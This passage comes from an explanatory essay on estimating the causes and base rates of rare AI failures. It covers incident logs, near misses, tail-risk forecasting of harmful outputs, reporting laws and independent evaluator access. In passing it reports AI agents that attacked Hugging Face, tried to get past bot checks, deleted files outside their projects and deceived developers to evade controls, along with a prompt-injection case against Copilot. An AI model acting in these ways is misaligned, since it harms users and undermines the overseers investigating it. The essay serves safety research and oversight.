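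The framework sorts factors but does not rank them, so Microsoft could not use it to determine whether the filter or the access to the inbox contributed more to EchoLeak. The categories also overlap. A badly designed reward can count as a system factor or a contextual one, and Ezell and colleagues advise choosing whichever category suggests a useful repair. They describe the framework as a source of hypotheses, which seems the right way to use it, because it is easy to list many plausible factors for almost any incident, as the Tempe crash showed.

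However, some of the information they request would make ranking possible. They want investigators to be able to reconstruct an incident using the exact model version, its settings and random seeds, and sometimes access to the model itself. An investigator could then send the EchoLeak email to Copilot a thousand times with each defence switched on or off and compare the results. This would measure how much each defence matters once such an email arrives. Microsoft would still have to look through its ordinary traffic to learn how often such emails arrive and do no harm.

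Public databases cover many companies but don't include the logs. Developers have them, but each developer sees only its own systems, and many analyses stay private. Ezell and colleagues therefore think governments are best placed to require the information and combine it, but doubt that regulators have enough technical expertise yet.

### Finding the uneventful runs

The simplest source of the missing rates is a company's own logs, and a random sample of them is enough. If 2% of runs have an impossible task, a sample of 10,000 logs will usually give an estimate between 1.7% and 2.3%. For most rare failures, uncertainty in the risk ratio will then come more from the small number of failures than from the sampling.

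Companies delete ordinary logs sooner than suspicious ones. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic's policy in 2025 was to keep conversations for 30 days by default and for up to two years if they violated its usage rules. Under agreements with some customers, it stored nothing. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer in settings where incidents are more likely or more serious. That would preserve records of more failures, but the surviving logs would be even less typical of ordinary use. Companies could also keep a small random sample of ordinary logs for the same period. If they removed personal details, the loss of privacy would be modest.

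Near misses are another source of data, and there are usually many more of them than failures. One of Transluce's entries from October 2026 describes agents that tried to get past websites' bot checks during benchmark runs, with no evidence that any succeeded. Suppose a company's agents try to delete files outside their projects 2,000 times, and a permission check stops all but 20 of the attempts. The 2% of runs with impossible tasks account for half of the attempts and half of the deletions. Both counts give a risk ratio of 49 for runs with impossible tasks compared with other runs, but the 95% range is about 20 to 118 using the deletions and 45 to 53 using the attempts.

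This works only if the check is equally reliable in both kinds of run. If it misses 1% of attempts on possible tasks and 5% on impossible ones, the ratio for actual deletions is 245, five times the ratio for attempts. Near misses are more reliable for learning what makes an agent try something than for learning what lets it succeed.

Investigators can also match each failure with a similar uneventful run, as epidemiologists do when they compare patients with similar healthy people. Suppose they pair 100 failed runs with successful runs by the same model for the same customer in the same week. In 30 pairs only the failed run had an ambiguous task, and in 10 pairs only the successful run did. The other 60 pairs, in which both runs or neither had an ambiguous task, don't affect the estimate. When failures are rare, the risk ratio for ambiguous tasks is approximately 30/10 = 3, with a 95% confidence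 interval of about 1.5 to 6.1.

The comparison needs only 200 transcripts, and differences between customers can't explain the result. But it can't measure the effect of anything used for matching, including the model and its training, and it doesn't provide a base rate.

### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

All of these methods require failures or near misses to have happened already, and a developer may have neither before releasing a model. Jones and colleagues developed a method for this situation. It relies on the fact that a query can have a measurable chance of producing a bad answer even if it hasn't yet produced one. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability. Developers can estimate it by asking the same query many times or, for a particular harmful sentence, by using the probabilities the model gives to its words.

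The forecast has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p for each query in a test set of, for example, 1,000.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which is higher for riskier queries.
3. Take the ten highest scores. Fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the share that matters in deployment, such as 1 in 100,000.

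If ψ(n) is the score that only 1 query in n exceeds, the line is

log(1/n) = aψ(n) + b, so ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a,

where the test set supplies a and b, and a is negative. Converting back with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)) gives the probability for the riskiest query that the developer should expect among n.

The method assumes that each time the number of queries grows tenfold, the number of zeros in the riskiest query's odds of producing a harmful answer (more exactly, −log₁₀ p) shrinks by the same proportion. For example, if the riskiest query in 100 has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of producing a harmful answer and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance, the figure falls from 6 to 4. It is then assumed to fall by another third with each further tenfold increase.

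| Number of queries | −log₁₀ p for the riskiest | Chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 |

A test with one answer per query would almost certainly have found nothing wrong in the first 1,000 queries. But the forecast is sensitive to small errors. If the chance at 1,000 queries were really about 1 in 32,000, the forecast for 100,000 would be about 1 in 340.

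Jones and colleagues mainly tested the method on queries asking how to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Many of the probabilities were so small that such errors made little practical difference.

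The direction of the errors is more reassuring, because the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the queries. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they may lead a developer to release an unsafe model. In a smaller and more realistic test, which counted any answer containing a key term as harmful, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether at least one query would have more than a 50% chance of producing a harmful answer.

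Another experiment is closer to the failures of AI agents. Jones and colleagues gave a Claude model different system prompts, such as telling it to act as a medical or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. But a model's answers to such questions may be a poor guide to what it does with real tools.

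The method assumes that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Attackers who learn from their failures and customers who find new uses for a model will break this assumption. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, so a forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion would extend three orders of magnitude beyond the range they checked. The method also treats queries separately, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face changed each other's chances of misbehaving.

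A good forecast would indicate how often to expect a failure, the base rate that incident records lack, but it still wouldn't explain why one happened. The ten riskiest queries may offer clues to the causes, because an investigator can read them and test whether removing something they share lowers the probability of failure.

Several groups have since found ways to measure the underlying probabilities with less computation. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) draw answers from an unsafe version of the model and weight each by how likely the real model is to give it, relative to the unsafe one. If half of the unsafe model's answers are harmful, and the real model is 5,000 times less likely to give each of those, the real model's probability of harm is 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. Their method can estimate probabilities of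 about that size with 500 samples, whereas 500 samples from the real model would include no harmful answers about 95% of the time.

An unsafe version of the model takes extra training and may miss kinds of harm that only the real model produces. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid both problems by using only the original model. They repeatedly shift sampling towards partial answers that seem likely, based on the model's internal activity, to lead to the rare event, and weight the results to correct for the shift.

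*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) aims to estimate probabilities as low as one in a billion by breaking the path to a rare output into stages. If each of nine stages has a 1 in 10 chance of following from the last, the whole path has a one in a billion chance, but a researcher only has to measure chances of 1 in 10.

Choosing the right queries remains a problem. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) reports estimates, for 12 models, of how often an answer would use an extreme amount of computing resources. The estimates varied substantially with the set of prompts as well as the model. A very precise probability for the wrong set of prompts could therefore mislead a developer more than a rough one for the right set.

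### What reporting laws require about cause

Laws could require companies to supply the missing information, but so far they require little of it. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, the provider of an AI system that the Act classes as high-risk must report a serious incident once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". It must normally do so within 15 days of learning of the incident. This requirement was due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems.

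"Reasonable likelihood" is presumably a lower standard than the "more likely than not" used in civil courts, which makes sense for a report meant to start an investigation. But the provider judges the likelihood, and it will find a link more plausible when the cause is familiar. If providers report 60% of the incidents that involve a well-known hazard and 20% of the rest, the hazard's apparent risk ratio will be three times its true value.

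The Act also requires a provider to investigate after reporting an incident, but the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authorities. Without this rule, a company could repair its system before anyone could re-run the failure.

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents. Ezell and colleagues quote the third draft of the EU's code of practice for these developers, which calls for the chain of events and "a root cause analysis", including the factors that contributed to the harmful output. They point out that the EU had not explained how to carry out such an analysis or what information to use.

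California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires less. Developers of the most advanced models must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. The report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model, but it doesn't have to explain the cause.

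Under SB 53, causation mainly affects what counts as an incident. Loss of control over a model qualifies only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the attack on Hugging Face would not have qualified on that ground. The law also covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to produce it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law therefore leaves out many of the near misses that would be most useful for estimating rates. Neither Article 73 nor SB 53 requires a company to say how many similar runs ended without an incident.

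### METR's questions and investigators' access

METR published its own proposals for investigating serious incidents on 28 July 2026, shortly after the attack on Hugging Face. As The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes them, investigators should ask:

- Which models were involved, under what conditions, and with which safeguards?
- How did the agent's reasoning change during the incident?
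- Did the agent try to deceive people, or work with other copies of the model?
- Would it have done something worse in different circumstances?
- Did particular training runs reinforce the behaviour, or did it appear suddenly?
- Would the developer's planned repairs reliably deal with the cause?

A transcript can largely answer the first three questions. The others require running the models under different conditions. METR also wants investigators to interview staff and to search training data with AI classifiers, which could show how often similar behaviour occurred in training. For the most thorough investigations, it suggests removing parts of the training data and measuring how the model's behaviour changes. This would be the most direct test of a cause in training, but it could be very expensive for a large model. METR accepts that a full investigation might take weeks or months and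 suggests publishing narrower findings first.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that a harmful action doesn't by itself show that a model knowingly went against its developer's wishes, and that researchers looking into worrying behaviour have mostly found more innocent explanations. In Anthropic's investigation of Claude's intrusions, however, the first explanation was more innocent than the later one. The first plausible account of a model's motives can be wrong in either direction, which is another reason to look beyond the transcript.

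Timing also affects what outsiders can learn. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees.

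In October 2026 Anthropic began giving METR staff access to its internal AI tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, and that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. METR took no payment for its August investigation at OpenAI (METR, 2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the arrangement covers six METR employees and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

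This is an improvement on the terms of METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report, which Anthropic could have blocked. But the power to redact can still keep important evidence from readers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, disclose that there were redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

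In November, OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Redactions could be especially damaging to explanations of rare failures. Anthropic gives computing and training information as examples of what it considers commercially sensitive, but an investigator may need that kind of information to work out how many runs a failure rate covers or whether training rewarded the behaviour. A company could let investigators publish every detail of a failed run and still withhold the number of runs that went well. Rounded figures might be a reasonable compromise. If readers learn that an agent failed 7 times in "between 10,000 and 100,000" comparable runs, they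 can't calculate the exact rate, but they can tell it is far higher than one in a million.
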